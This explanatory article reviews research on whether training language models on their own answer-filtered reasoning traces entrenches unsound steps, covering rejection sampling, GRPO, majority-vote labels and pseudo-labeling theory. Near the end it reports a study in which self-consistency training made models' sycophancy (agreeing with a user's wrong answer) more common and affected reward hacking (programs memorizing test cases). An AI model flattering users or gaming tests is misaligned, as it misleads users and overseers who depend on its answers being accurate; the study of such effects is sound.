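# Does training a model on its own filtered reasoning entrench spurious reasoning?

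## How models are trained on their own filtered reasoning

Large language models usually do better on problems in mathematics, science and programming when they write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before answering. Traces are also useful training material, but having people write them takes time and money, so developers often have the model write its own. The model attempts a large set of problems, a filter discards some of the attempts, and the developers train the model on the rest. This is a form of self-training, which means training a model on outputs or labels it produced itself.

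A model trained on a random sample of its own output would, on average, stay the same, because it would be learning to write what it already writes. Any gain or loss therefore comes from the filter keeping some reasoning traces more often than others. Most filters in use check only the final answer, and how this affects the reasoning steps is an open question.

### Rejection sampling

The basic version of the loop is called rejection sampling, after a statistical method that draws samples from an easy distribution, discards those that fail a test, and treats the rest as samples from the distribution one wants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reference work on training models after pretraining, describes the language-model version, in which the current model generates answers and a second model scores them to determine which to keep. For problems with known answers,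 checking each output against the correct answer can replace the scoring model.

In each round, the developer samples several reasoning traces from the model for a problem whose answer is known, with enough randomness that the traces differ. A short program extracts the final answer from each trace and compares it with the known one. The developer discards the traces with wrong answers and fine-tunes the model on the rest, training it further to reproduce them word by word when given the problem. The new model can then attempt the problems again.

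Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave an early description of this loop for language models in *STaR*. They prompted GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, with about ten worked examples and had it write one trace per problem, taking the most likely next word at each step. They fine-tuned the model on the traces that reached the right answer and repeated the process until accuracy levelled off. To limit overfitting, they restarted each round of fine-tuning from the original GPT-J. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 36.6% with worked examples alone to 68.8%.

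A loop like this eventually stops improving the model, because the model learns only from problems it can already solve. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step called rationalization. For each failed problem, they put the correct answer in the prompt and had the model write a trace leading to it. They then deleted this hint from the training copy, as if the model had found the answer unaided. Accuracy rose to 72.5%, about the same as that of a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. But rationalization also weakens whatever evidence the filter provided, because reaching an answer that is already in the prompt shows very little about the reasoning in between. The paper acknowledges the wider problem that bad reasoning can lead to right answers. Guessing alone gets a fifth of five-way questions right, and sampling with more randomness produced more right answers from wrong reasoning.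 The paper leaves open how to filter out bad reasoning.

A year later, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, used many samples but only one round, a method they called rejection sampling fine-tuning. They started with a model already fine-tuned on human-written solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They drew 100 traces per problem, ran the equations in Python to check the calculations, and dropped any trace with a wrong calculation or final answer. They then kept one trace for each distinct list of equations. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this reduced 53 correct traces per problem to about five. Fine-tuning the pretrained model on these and the human solutions raised test accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. A 33-billion-parameter model gained nothing. It produced more correct traces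 but fewer than three distinct ones per problem, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that variety among the kept traces drives the improvement.

### A right answer from two wrong steps

A shop takes 20 percent off everything. What do two $50 shirts cost together? Each shirt costs $40 after the discount, so the two cost $80.

Suppose a model instead writes that 20 percent off means $20 off, so the first shirt costs 50 − 20 = 30 dollars. It then writes that the discount applies only once, so the second shirt costs 50 dollars and the total is 30 + 50 = 80 dollars. The first mistake takes $10 too much off one shirt and the second fails to take $10 off the other, so they cancel and the answer is right.

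An unsound trace contains a step that is wrong or does not support what follows, whether or not its final answer is correct. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses a language model to audit solutions under a similar rule, counting the reasoning as flawed if any step is invalid or unsupported. *FAPO* (2025) found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the traces with correct answers from various models. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the flaws of one trained model into six types, including "Miracle Steps", where a correct result appears without a derivation that a reader can follow.

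Together, the two mistakes about the shirts amount to subtracting the percentage from the total as though it were a number of dollars. For two shirts at *p* dollars each and a discount of *d* percent, this rule gives 2*p* − *d*, while the true price is 2*p* − 2*pd*/100. These agree whenever 2*p* = 100, so if the prices in the training problems always add up to $100, the rule never fails there. It is then a shortcut, a way of reaching answers that works on the training problems for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. With two $60 shirts and a 20 percent discount, it gives $100 instead of $96. The Python check that Yuan and colleagues ran would not catch the shortcut, because 50 − 20 = 30 and 30 + 50 = 80 are both correct arithmetic.

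Whether a round of training spreads unsound traces depends on how their pass rate, the share that the filter keeps, compares with that of sound traces. Say that 30% of a model's traces are unsound, and that the filter keeps 60% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. Unsound traces then make up 12.5% of the training set, and a model that imitated the set perfectly would write fewer of them than before. If the pass rates were equal, the share would stay at 30%. If unsound traces passed more often than sound ones, their share would grow, and further rounds would compound the growth. Training entrenches a shortcut or an unsound pattern when it raises its share in this way or makes it harder to remove later.

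### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

Most current reasoning models are also trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a continuous version of this loop. A program checks each final answer and assigns a reward, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training then makes high-reward traces more likely. It updates the model after every small batch, and the updated model generates the next batch.

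The two procedures are close mathematically. For any one problem,

∇ log P(correct) = E[ ∇ log p(trace) | the trace is correct ].

The right-hand side is the average fine-tuning update on traces that pass a correct-answer check, provided the traces are newly sampled from the current model. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that fine-tuning on them therefore performs gradient ascent on the logarithm of the probability of success, whereas the simplest form of reinforcement learning does so on the probability itself. In practice, the samples often come from an earlier model. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) points out that rejection fine-tuning draws a finite pool of samples from a fixed base model and can overfit to that pool.

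The other difference is that rejection fine-tuning discards failed traces, while Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, trains on them. GRPO samples a group of traces for one problem and weights each trace by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two traces in a group of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right trace gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right traces more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A group whose traces are all right or all wrong contributes nothing.

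Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning on a synthetic counting task, using a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base. With the same 73 training problems, the model scored 77.8% on test problems after GRPO and 66.9% after one round of rejection fine-tuning, no better than its 67.3% before training. Three rounds of rejection fine-tuning, with fresh samples for the second and third, closed about 30% of the gap with GRPO. The filter may be part of the reason. In a set of problems of mixed difficulty, only 595 of the 7,961 traces it kept came from hard problems, so rejection fine-tuning trained the model mostly on problems it could already solve. The comparison covers one task and one base model, and the size of the gap may differ on others.

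GRPO uses failed traces too, but it gives every step in a trace the same weight. The unsound shirt trace gets the same +1.7 as a sound one, and a trace that reasons correctly until a slip in the last subtraction gets −0.6 on every line. Developers can also combine the two loops. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with reinforcement learning, then with rejection sampling and fine-tuning, then with reinforcement learning again.

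### Three filters

All the examples so far use the correct-answer filter, which keeps a trace if its final answer matches a known one. This filter misses mistakes that don't change the answer. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) observes that most methods of this kind assume that a right answer means right reasoning. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) notes that a trace with a wrong answer may still consist largely of valid steps, which the filter discards along with the invalid ones.

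When nobody knows the correct answer to a problem, the model's own most frequent answer, called the majority label, can be used in its place. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 traces per problem and gave a reward of 1 to traces that reached the most common answer and 0 to the others. This filter tests agreement, so it removes a slip that one trace makes and the others avoid, but a mistake that most traces share becomes the label. If the model usually applies the shortcut to the $60 shirts, the majority label is $100 and the filter removes the sound traces. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that extra samples make the vote more stable without correcting a wrong majority, and that in general nobody can identify a wrong majority without outside supervision.

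An attribution filter measures how much the final answer depends on a reasoning trace, or on parts of it, and uses that measurement to decide what to keep. In *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, Wang, Liu and Ren (2026) split traces into segments at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" and scored each segment's influence on the model's prediction of the correct answer. In traces that a model had generated itself, they classed about a third of the segments as important. They trained only on those segments and left the others in place as context. The other segments contained more repetition and more abandoned lines of thought.

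The self-generated traces had already passed a correct-answer filter, so attribution supplemented that filter. A step can influence the answer without being valid. In the shirt trace, the final 80 depends on the 30 and the 50, so an accurate measure of dependence would mark both wrong steps as important.

### The older loop: pseudo-labeling

Researchers have trained classifiers in a similar loop for decades, using pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions treated as the true labels of unlabeled examples. The survey *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard procedure, which matches filtered training on reasoning almost step for step.

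| Step | Pseudo-labeling a classifier | Filtered self-training on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Train on a small labeled set | Take a pretrained model, often with some human-written solutions |
| Produce | Predict a class for each unlabeled example | Sample one or more traces for each problem |
| Select | Keep the confident predictions | Keep traces that match a known answer or the majority label |
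| Train | Retrain on true labels and pseudo-labels together | Fine-tune on the kept traces |
| Repeat | Until no example remains to label | Until accuracy stops rising |

Selection also matters when classifiers are trained on their own labels. Amini and colleagues note that labeling every example in the first pass would produce a classifier that performs just like the initial one. The characteristic failure is called confirmation bias, in which a model grows more confident in an error because it is trained on that error. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied this in image classifiers in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. They preferred soft pseudo-labels, which record the model's probability for every class, to hard ones, which record only the most probable class.

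Majority-label training is the closest match to the older loop, but it uses agreement among samples instead of confidence. It also lacks the set of true labels that the older loop keeps in its training data throughout. *TraPO* (2025) restores such a set by mixing in problems with known answers to tie the reward to correctness.

The comparison is looser for the correct-answer filter. A classifier outputs only a label, so an outside check on that label covers its whole output. A reasoning model also produces a long string of steps, and a known answer can only be used to check the final answer. A trace that passes the filter is, in effect, a true label for the answer plus pseudo-labels for the steps, which nothing outside the model has checked. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) makes the related argument that pseudo-labeling for reasoning has to cover the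 reasoning as well as the answer.

Researchers disagree about what happens to those unchecked steps over rounds of training. Some think training on right-answer traces strengthens the flawed steps inside them, and experiments by Setlur and colleagues support this view. Others think repeated training tends to remove errors, because errors vary while sound reasoning converges on the same answers. They can cite Zuo and colleagues, whose models became more accurate than the majority votes they started from. A third view is that flawed steps do little harm, because a model can still learn to reach right answers when some steps in its training traces are wrong.

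## The case that filtering entrenches errors

People who expect filtered self-training to strengthen bad reasoning start from arithmetic that applies to any model trained on its own predictions. Suppose a classifier that sorts photographs into ships and planes sees a ship but gives "plane" a probability of 0.60. Nobody has labeled the photograph, so the training program uses the more likely class, "plane", as a hard pseudo-label and trains the classifier on it.

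For two classes, the classifier's score is a logit, the logarithm of the odds. Here the logit for plane is log(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. Under cross-entropy, the standard training loss, each training step changes it as follows:

change in logit = step size × (label − probability)

A hard label for plane sets its target probability to 1. With a step size of 1, the first step adds 0.40 to the logit, which raises the probability of plane from 0.60 to 0.69. The next two steps raise it to 0.75 and 0.80, although the classifier has learned nothing new about the picture. The increments shrink as the probability nears 1 but never turn negative, so further training keeps raising the probability of the wrong label, which is a simple case of confirmation bias.

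If the training program instead used the classifier's own prediction of 0.60 as a soft label, the difference in the brackets would be zero and the classifier would not change. Soft labels like those Arazo and colleagues preferred therefore weaken the push toward certainty, but a soft label that merely repeats the current prediction does not correct the original mistake.

True labels can counteract wrong pseudo-labels. Suppose a group of ship pictures shares one logit for "plane", and the group has *r* unlabeled pictures for every labeled one. In each pass, the "plane" pseudo-labels raise the logit by *r*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current probability of plane, and the true label lowers it by *p*. These changes cancel at *p* = *r*/(1 + *r*). With three unlabeled pictures per labeled one, *p* settles at 0.75 and the classifier stays wrong. With fewer than one, *p* drops below one half and the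 pseudo-labels flip to "ship", so further training on them reinforces the correct label.

### Lopsided labels from balanced pictures

Real classifiers make this kind of mistake systematically. In *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) examined FixMatch, a widely used pseudo-labeling method, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. FixMatch predicts a class for a lightly altered copy of each unlabeled picture, keeps the prediction as a pseudo-label if it is confident enough, and trains the classifier to give the same answer for a heavily altered copy. Although every class had the same number of labeled pictures and the same number of unlabeled ones, the pseudo-labels were badly unbalanced. The imbalance was worst early in training, but it persisted. For instance, FixMatch often labeled ships as planes.

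The same thing happened with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. On ImageNet, a roughly balanced set of 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes, it assigned more than 3,500 pictures to one class, about three times the true number. Wang and colleagues attributed the imbalance mostly to resemblance between classes, since the classes that CLIP rarely chose usually had close look-alikes. Raising the confidence threshold could make the imbalance worse. Pseudo-labeling usually filters by confidence, so here the filter could favor classes that the model already overused.

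Their correction keeps a running average of the probability that the model gives each class, updated after every batch, and subtracts a multiple of its logarithm:

adjusted logit = logit − λ × log(running average)

Suppose the running averages are 0.15 for plane and 0.05 for ship, and λ is 0.5, the value they used. The adjustment adds 0.95 to the logit for plane and 1.50 to the logit for ship. For the photograph above, this lowers the probability of plane from 0.60 to 0.46, so the pseudo-label changes to ship, the correct class. The method also changes the training loss to require a wider margin between overused and neglected classes.

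With only four labeled pictures per class, the full method raised FixMatch's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.1% to 94.6%. The subtraction alone raised it to 93.3%, most of the gain. With 25 labeled pictures per class, the gain shrank to half a percentage point, as expected if true labels limit the bias. Without any training on ImageNet labels, CLIP classified 59.6% of the test pictures correctly. Ordinary self-training on its confident predictions reduced this to 55.7%, while debiased self-training raised it to 68.3%. So self-training made the model worse despite the confidence filter, and correcting one systematic bias was enough to reverse the result.

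The correction needs a fixed list of classes to average over. Reasoning steps have no such list, and a model may write a step often because the step is right.

### From labels to reasoning steps

Fine-tuning on a reasoning trace also uses hard labels. At each position, the word in the trace counts as 1 and every other word as 0. But developers usually sample the traces, so the less likely word sometimes becomes the label. Suppose a model opens a problem with an unsound step with probability 0.60 and a sound one with probability 0.40. In 60% of samples, training adds 0.40 to the logit for the unsound step, and in the other 40% it subtracts 0.60, so the average change is zero. Zelikman and colleagues had their model take the most likely word every time, so the changes no longer averaged to zero. Whenever the answer was right, the trace worked like the pseudo-label "plane".

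A filter upsets the balance. If traces with the unsound step have a pass rate of *a* and traces with the sound step a pass rate of *b*, the average change in the logit is proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*),

where *p* is the probability of the unsound step. A shortcut can have the higher pass rate even when the filter checks answers. The shirt shortcut never fails on problems where the prices add up to $100, while the sound calculation has more places for a slip. If the shortcut passes every time and the sound method nine times in ten, each round favors the shortcut.

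Unsound steps can also become more common even when they pass the filter no more often than sound ones. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning narrows the range of right-answer traces through two biases, one in which traces it selects and one in how strongly it reinforces them. Suppose a model chooses an unsound step that still leads to the right answer with probability 0.5, a sound step that leads to the right answer with probability 0.2, and a step that leads to a wrong answer with probability 0.3. If right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.7. The simplest form of reinforcement learning changes each step's logit, on average, by the step's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The unsound step's logit rises by 0.15 and the sound step's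 by only 0.06, because the model samples the sound step less often. After one update with a learning rate of 1, the unsound step's share of right-answer traces rises from 71% to 73%, although every trace of either kind passes the filter.

The same arithmetic favors sound reasoning wherever it is more common than spurious reasoning. The case for entrenchment is therefore strongest for mistakes that a model makes often and that the training problems rarely expose.

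### More right answers, worse results

For reasoning models, the claim goes back largely to Setlur and colleagues. They had two larger models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, write new problems with worked solutions, modeled on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. They then fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B on growing amounts of this data. The error rate fell slowly, roughly as *D*^−0.15 on GSM8K and *D*^−0.05 on MATH, where *D* is the number of synthetic examples. Doubling the data therefore cut errors by about 10% on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

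To test self-training, they then drew 100 traces per problem from the fine-tuned model, kept up to four distinct ones with the right answer, and trained the pretrained DeepSeek model on those. This worked about as well as doubling the number of problems and solutions from the larger models. Even a single self-generated solution per problem beat a single solution from the larger models by more than 1%. Setlur and colleagues argue that a model's own text is easier for it to fit because the pretrained model already gives such text a higher probability and so has less need to memorize it. The study that provides the main evidence for entrenchment therefore also found self-training very useful, up to a point.

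With the number of problems fixed at 8,000 or 16,000, test error levelled off as the number of self-generated traces rose from 10,000 to 50,000, and on GSM8K it went back up.

Setlur and colleagues attribute this to useless or wrong steps in traces that passed the correct-answer filter. In one example, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice that. The model adds the gifts to get $45, then states that Betty needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars. It ignores that figure, calculates 100 / 2 = 50, and subtracts 45 to get the right answer, $5. Fine-tuning trains the model to predict each step from everything before it. Because a valid step follows the useless one here, the model can learn to write the useless step before the valid one. On another problem, a useless figure like the 200 may end up in the answer. Imitation-learning researchers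 call this causal confusion, in which the learner copies something that merely accompanied the expert's good decisions.

To test the explanation, Setlur and colleagues inserted spurious steps into traces that had reached the right answer, and all the altered traces still ended with that answer. They found these steps by sampling from the fine-tuned model on each problem and looking for steps after which its attempts to finish mostly failed. A model trained on the altered traces did worse than the model that had written them, and in spot checks it often produced more steps of the same kind.

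This shows that spurious steps can cause the damage if there are enough of them. It is weaker evidence that they caused the original plateau, since training on more and more traces for the same 8,000 problems could cause overfitting by itself. The planted steps were also unusual because they normally lead to wrong answers, and a correct-answer filter removes most traces that contain such steps. The unsound steps that survive filtering in ordinary training are more often ones the model recovers from, and these may do less harm.

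### Credit for single steps

The remedy that Setlur and colleagues propose makes use of the traces that a correct-answer filter throws away. Let Q_i be the probability that the model reaches the right answer when it continues from the end of step *i*. One can estimate this by having the model finish the problem several times from that point. The advantage of the step is the change it brings about:

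A_i = Q_i − Q_(i−1)

If 70% of attempts that start just before a step succeed, and 20% of those that start just after it do, the step has an advantage of −0.5. Steps with a high advantage are critical, meaning the solution depends on getting them right. Training should make these steps more likely and steps with a very low advantage less likely.

In practice, Setlur and colleagues used an approximation that needed less compute. They took eight wrong traces per problem, estimated Q after every step, and cut each trace off at the first step where Q was lowest. They paired the shortened trace with a correct solution and trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. Because the trace stops at the decisive mistake, training does not penalize later steps that followed validly from it. They scored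 each step by the best of five attempts to finish. A step from which a single attempt succeeds a quarter of the time gets a Q of 0.76, so only steps from which the model almost never recovers get a low Q.

This is based on a theorem that DPO has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by exp(A/β), where β is a constant. The theorem assumes that the two members of each pair share all their earlier steps and differ only in the next one, and that the pairs follow a certain distribution. The cut-off traces only approximate those conditions.

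This per-step DPO matched the performance of fine-tuning on eight times as many synthetic problems, while self-training on right-answer traces alone matched fine-tuning on twice as many. Per-step DPO also improved the accuracy of the model with planted steps by more than 6%. In a further experiment on MATH, Setlur and colleagues added low-scoring steps from right-answer traces to the rejected side as well, which lowered the error at every data size they tried.

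Pairing whole right-answer traces with whole wrong-answer traces gave no improvement over the first fine-tuned model, and results got worse as the number of problems grew. Like GRPO, such pairing treats every step in a trace alike, including the one with Betty's 200 dollars. So the failed traces were useful because they showed where the reasoning went wrong, not just because they added text to train against.

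The advantage measures whether a step leads to right answers, which is not quite the same as whether the step is valid. In the shirt trace with two mistakes that cancel, the first mistake, 50 − 20 = 30, would get a low advantage because consistent reasoning from there gives $60 for both shirts. The second mistake would get a high advantage because it brings the total back to $80.

If a model already uses a shortcut nearly always, and the shortcut nearly always works on the training problems, its estimated advantage will be high and training will strengthen it further. Setlur and colleagues call this a downward spiral and demonstrated a version of it on a toy task, in which a model is given a star-shaped graph and has to write out the path from the center to a given end point. Only the first move is hard, because the model can copy the rest from its input, and ordinary fine-tuning tends to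 make the model memorize that first move. Per-step DPO sharply reduced test error when they began it after 60 or 200 iterations of fine-tuning, but brought no improvement when they began it after 580. By then the memorized moves already led to right answers on the training graphs, so the advantage estimates did not identify them as errors. This is direct evidence that more training can make a shortcut harder to remove, though the task is far simpler than solving math problems in words.

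### Loops without an answer check

A correct-answer filter does not select for many properties of a text. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to such properties over several rounds of training, using models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the models continued American news articles, and each generation trained on continuations written by the previous one. The researchers raised the share of right-leaning articles among the prompts each round, to imitate an audience in which the better-served group stays and the other gradually leaves.

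Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own text for three rounds. On a balanced test set, the share of its continuations that a separate classifier labeled right-leaning rose from 56% to 71%. The share rose only to 60% when they used real articles instead, with the same shift in prompts, so most of the increase came from training on generated text. It rose to 65% when they restarted each round from the original model. Keeping the data from earlier rounds slowed the increase but did not reverse it.

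In mathematics, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard problems narrowed over the rounds, but this was because the models became less accurate overall.

None of these loops filtered for correct answers, so they provide limited evidence about training on checked answers. They do suggest that a tendency can drift even when nobody selects for it. Selection could also reduce the drift. On the news task, Wang and colleagues reduced it most by generating several continuations, choosing among them for fluency and similarity to the real article, and drawing more heavily on the neglected group.

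*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) gives a cleaner example of a model learning its own mistakes. Small models learned addition and then trained on their own answers to longer and longer sums. With each round, a model's accuracy fell further on the sums it had got wrong in its training data. For weak models, more self-generated data made the problem worse. Patterned errors, such as dropped digits, also did more harm than random ones. Confirmation bias predicts this, since a repeated error pushes the model in the same direction each time, while random errors push it in different directions.

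### Later tests

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) is the most direct follow-up to Setlur and colleagues' claim. Zhang ran five rounds of self-training on GSM8K with a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and compared several filters. The strictest filter required a right answer, recomputed the arithmetic in each trace, checked for quantities that changed without explanation, and rejected impossible values such as negative numbers of people. It removed about 34% of the traces with right answers.

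| Filter | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Correct answer | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Correct answer and step checks | 80.5% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

The five-point gap in the last round supports the view that unchecked steps limit how much a model improves. Zhang also found that the share of right-answer traces passing the step checks rose under the strict filter and stayed flat or drifted down under the correct-answer filter. The evidence that the model got worse is weaker, because the drop from 86.6% to 85.8% is smaller than the one- or two-point variation between Zhang's runs, and the model remained well above its starting point. The 34% is also an imprecise count of unsound traces, because the check for unexplained changes matches names and can reject a sound trace in which "total" properly takes a new value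 several steps later.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) split reinforcement learning into its two halves, training some models only to make right-answer traces more likely and others only to make wrong-answer traces less likely. Reinforcing right answers improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a single try. But with more than eight tries per problem, the model solved fewer problems than before training, because its attempts had become too similar. The same training did not improve Qwen3-4B's results. Penalizing wrong answers improved both models regardless of the number of tries, and it brought Qwen3-4B to 94.0% on MATH on a single try, level with GRPO.

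The loss of variety fits the idea that training on right answers reinforces whatever the model already does most. Yet Zhu and colleagues penalized whole traces, with no credit for single steps, and their result is hard to reconcile with the failure of whole-trace pairs in Setlur and colleagues' earlier study. Setlur and colleagues built their main pairs in advance, while Zhu and colleagues drew fresh samples from the current model throughout training. This may explain the difference, because with fresh samples a habit that began to cause failures would soon appear in the penalized traces.

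Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) report evidence against this view in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with repeated rejection sampling, using only traces with right answers, and it averaged 52.3% on three mathematics tests. A version that corrected for slightly outdated samples and limited the size of updates reached 56.1%, and GRPO reached 56.3%. Variety dropped quickly, and GRPO overtook rejection sampling later in training, but discarding the failed traces lowered accuracy only slightly. The choice of problems may explain much of the difference from Setlur and colleagues. Xiong and colleagues drew on about 860,000 problems, which give a shortcut more chances to fail, whereas the decline Setlur and colleagues found appeared when a fixed set of 8,000 or 16,000 problems received more and more traces.

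Failed traces can even be useful as examples to imitate. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, included them in ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B, and their best method did 5.51% better outside the training domain than fine-tuning on right-answer traces alone. Setlur and colleagues had expected plain imitation of failed traces to teach a model more errors. Tian and colleagues credit the valid steps in these traces, and found that including the traces slowed overfitting. If they are right, losing those valid steps may cause part of the harm that people attribute to the unsound steps a filter keeps.

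Two studies from 2026 found that models got worse as self-training continued, though neither traces the decline to unsound reasoning. In *Third Eye*, Dutta, Padala and colleagues (2026) had five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters correct their own failures in mathematics and programming, then trained them on the corrections that passed an answer check or a set of tests. Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy barely changed after the first update, but after the second it was 3.2 points below the starting model's. SmolLM3-3B fell by 3.4 points and then by another 4.3, while Qwen3-4B barely changed. Each update used only two corrections, repeated hundreds of times. In a control experiment, training on reference solutions to the same problems under the same procedure gave scores 11.6 points lower than training on the models' own corrections. Errors in self-generated text can hardly be the main cause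 of the decline if correct solutions from outside do more damage. Dutta and colleagues also found more answers in a format that the scoring program could not read, which lowers the score even when the reasoning is sound.

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on programming problems with a pass-or-fail reward. In one long run, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps and was close to zero by step 200. Shorter runs with 3- and 7-billion-parameter models repeated the rise and fall. Lin attributes the fall to the model narrowing onto brittle patterns that had earned rewards. This resembles entrenchment, but the experiments did not isolate any particular unsound step. GRPO, which also learns from failed attempts, showed the same drop of about 17 points from peak to end within each short run of the 7-billion-parameter model.

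Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) is an exception. It planted flaws in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and then trained them to be consistent with themselves, in most cases by fine-tuning them on pseudo-labels they had generated, without checking against known answers. The paper also proves that when a method samples several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, selection amplifies a flaw if higher-scoring outputs are more likely to show it and suppresses the flaw if they are less likely to. When selection amplifies a flaw, sampling more outputs amplifies it at least as much.

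The results differed by flaw. Sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, grew more often than it shrank under all seven methods. Reward hacking, such as writing a program that merely memorizes its test cases, usually became rarer. Africa and Mani suggest that training for consistency strengthens behavior that stays the same across samples and weakens behavior that varies. They also planted a shortcut by training models on restaurant reviews in which mentions of "ambiance" correlated with particular ratings, then reversed the correlation in the test. Of the four flaws they planted, this one is the closest to the shortcuts that a correct-answer filter might let through, and self-training left it almost unchanged.

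## The case that self-training removes errors

People who expect self-training to remove errors start from the fact that a real classifier uses the same weights for every photograph. It therefore often cannot learn a wrong label for one ship without also misjudging the ships that resemble it. The arithmetic of confirmation bias leaves this out, because it covers only one photograph, or a group of photographs that share a logit.

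Suppose a classifier assigns pseudo-labels to ten nearly identical photographs of ships and gets one wrong. If a second classifier trained on those labels has to treat all ten photographs alike, it fits the labels best by calling every one a ship, and is then more accurate than the labels it learned from. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) proves a result of this kind for models whose original labels contain random mistakes. If the classes are well separated, the trained model's predictions on its own training examples can be more accurate than the original labels, and retraining on those predictions then improves the model. In one illustration, test accuracy rose from 89% to 97.67%.

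Random mistakes, however, are easier to correct than a classifier's own mistakes, which depend on the picture. FixMatch, for example, kept labeling ships as planes, and if all ten ships had the label "plane", no vote could correct them. Amini and colleagues note that unlabeled examples help only if their distribution is related to the classes. The useful question is how much mistakes can cluster before voting fails.

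### How correct neighbors outvote wrong labels

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, answer this with a condition called expansion. They count two pictures as neighbors if small changes, such as a data augmentation plus a slight perturbation, can turn both into the same picture. The neighborhood N(*V*) of a set of pictures *V* contains all the neighbors of its members. If P_i is the distribution of pictures in class *i*, the class satisfies (*a*, *c*)-expansion when every set *V* with P_i(*V*) ≤ *a* also satisfies

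P_i(N(*V*)) ≥ min{*c* P_i(*V*), 1}.

With *c* = 6, for instance, any 5% of the ship pictures must have neighbors that make up at least 30% of the ship pictures. This rules out small groups of ship pictures that resemble only one another, where a wrong label would have no correct labels nearby. Earlier researchers used a similar condition to analyze co-training, in which two classifiers label examples for each other.

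The theorem also needs the classes to lie apart. Let μ be the share of pictures whose true class could change under one of the small changes. Let *ā* be the share of wrong pseudo-labels in the class where they are most common. The theorem requires *ā* < 1/3 and (*ā*, *c̄*)-expansion with *c̄* > 3, and it sets *c* to the smaller of 1/*ā* and *c̄*. The student then minimizes a weighted sum of two quantities: how often it disagrees with the pseudo-labels, and how often a small change to a picture alters its answer. Under these conditions,

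Err(student) ≤ [2/(*c* − 1)] Err(pseudo-labels) + [2*c*/(*c* − 1)] μ.

If the pseudo-labels are wrong for 10% of the pictures in every class, with *c̄* = 6 and μ = 0.1%, then *c* is 6 and the student's error is at most 0.4 × 10% + 2.4 × 0.1% = 4.24%. If they are wrong for 30% of each class, *c* drops to 3.33 and the bound rises to 26.0%, a guaranteed improvement of only four percentage points. Concentrated mistakes can remove the guarantee even when the overall error rate is low. If 4% of all pseudo-labels are wrong, but all the mistakes fall in one of ten equally common classes, then 40% of that class is mislabeled and the theorem does not apply.

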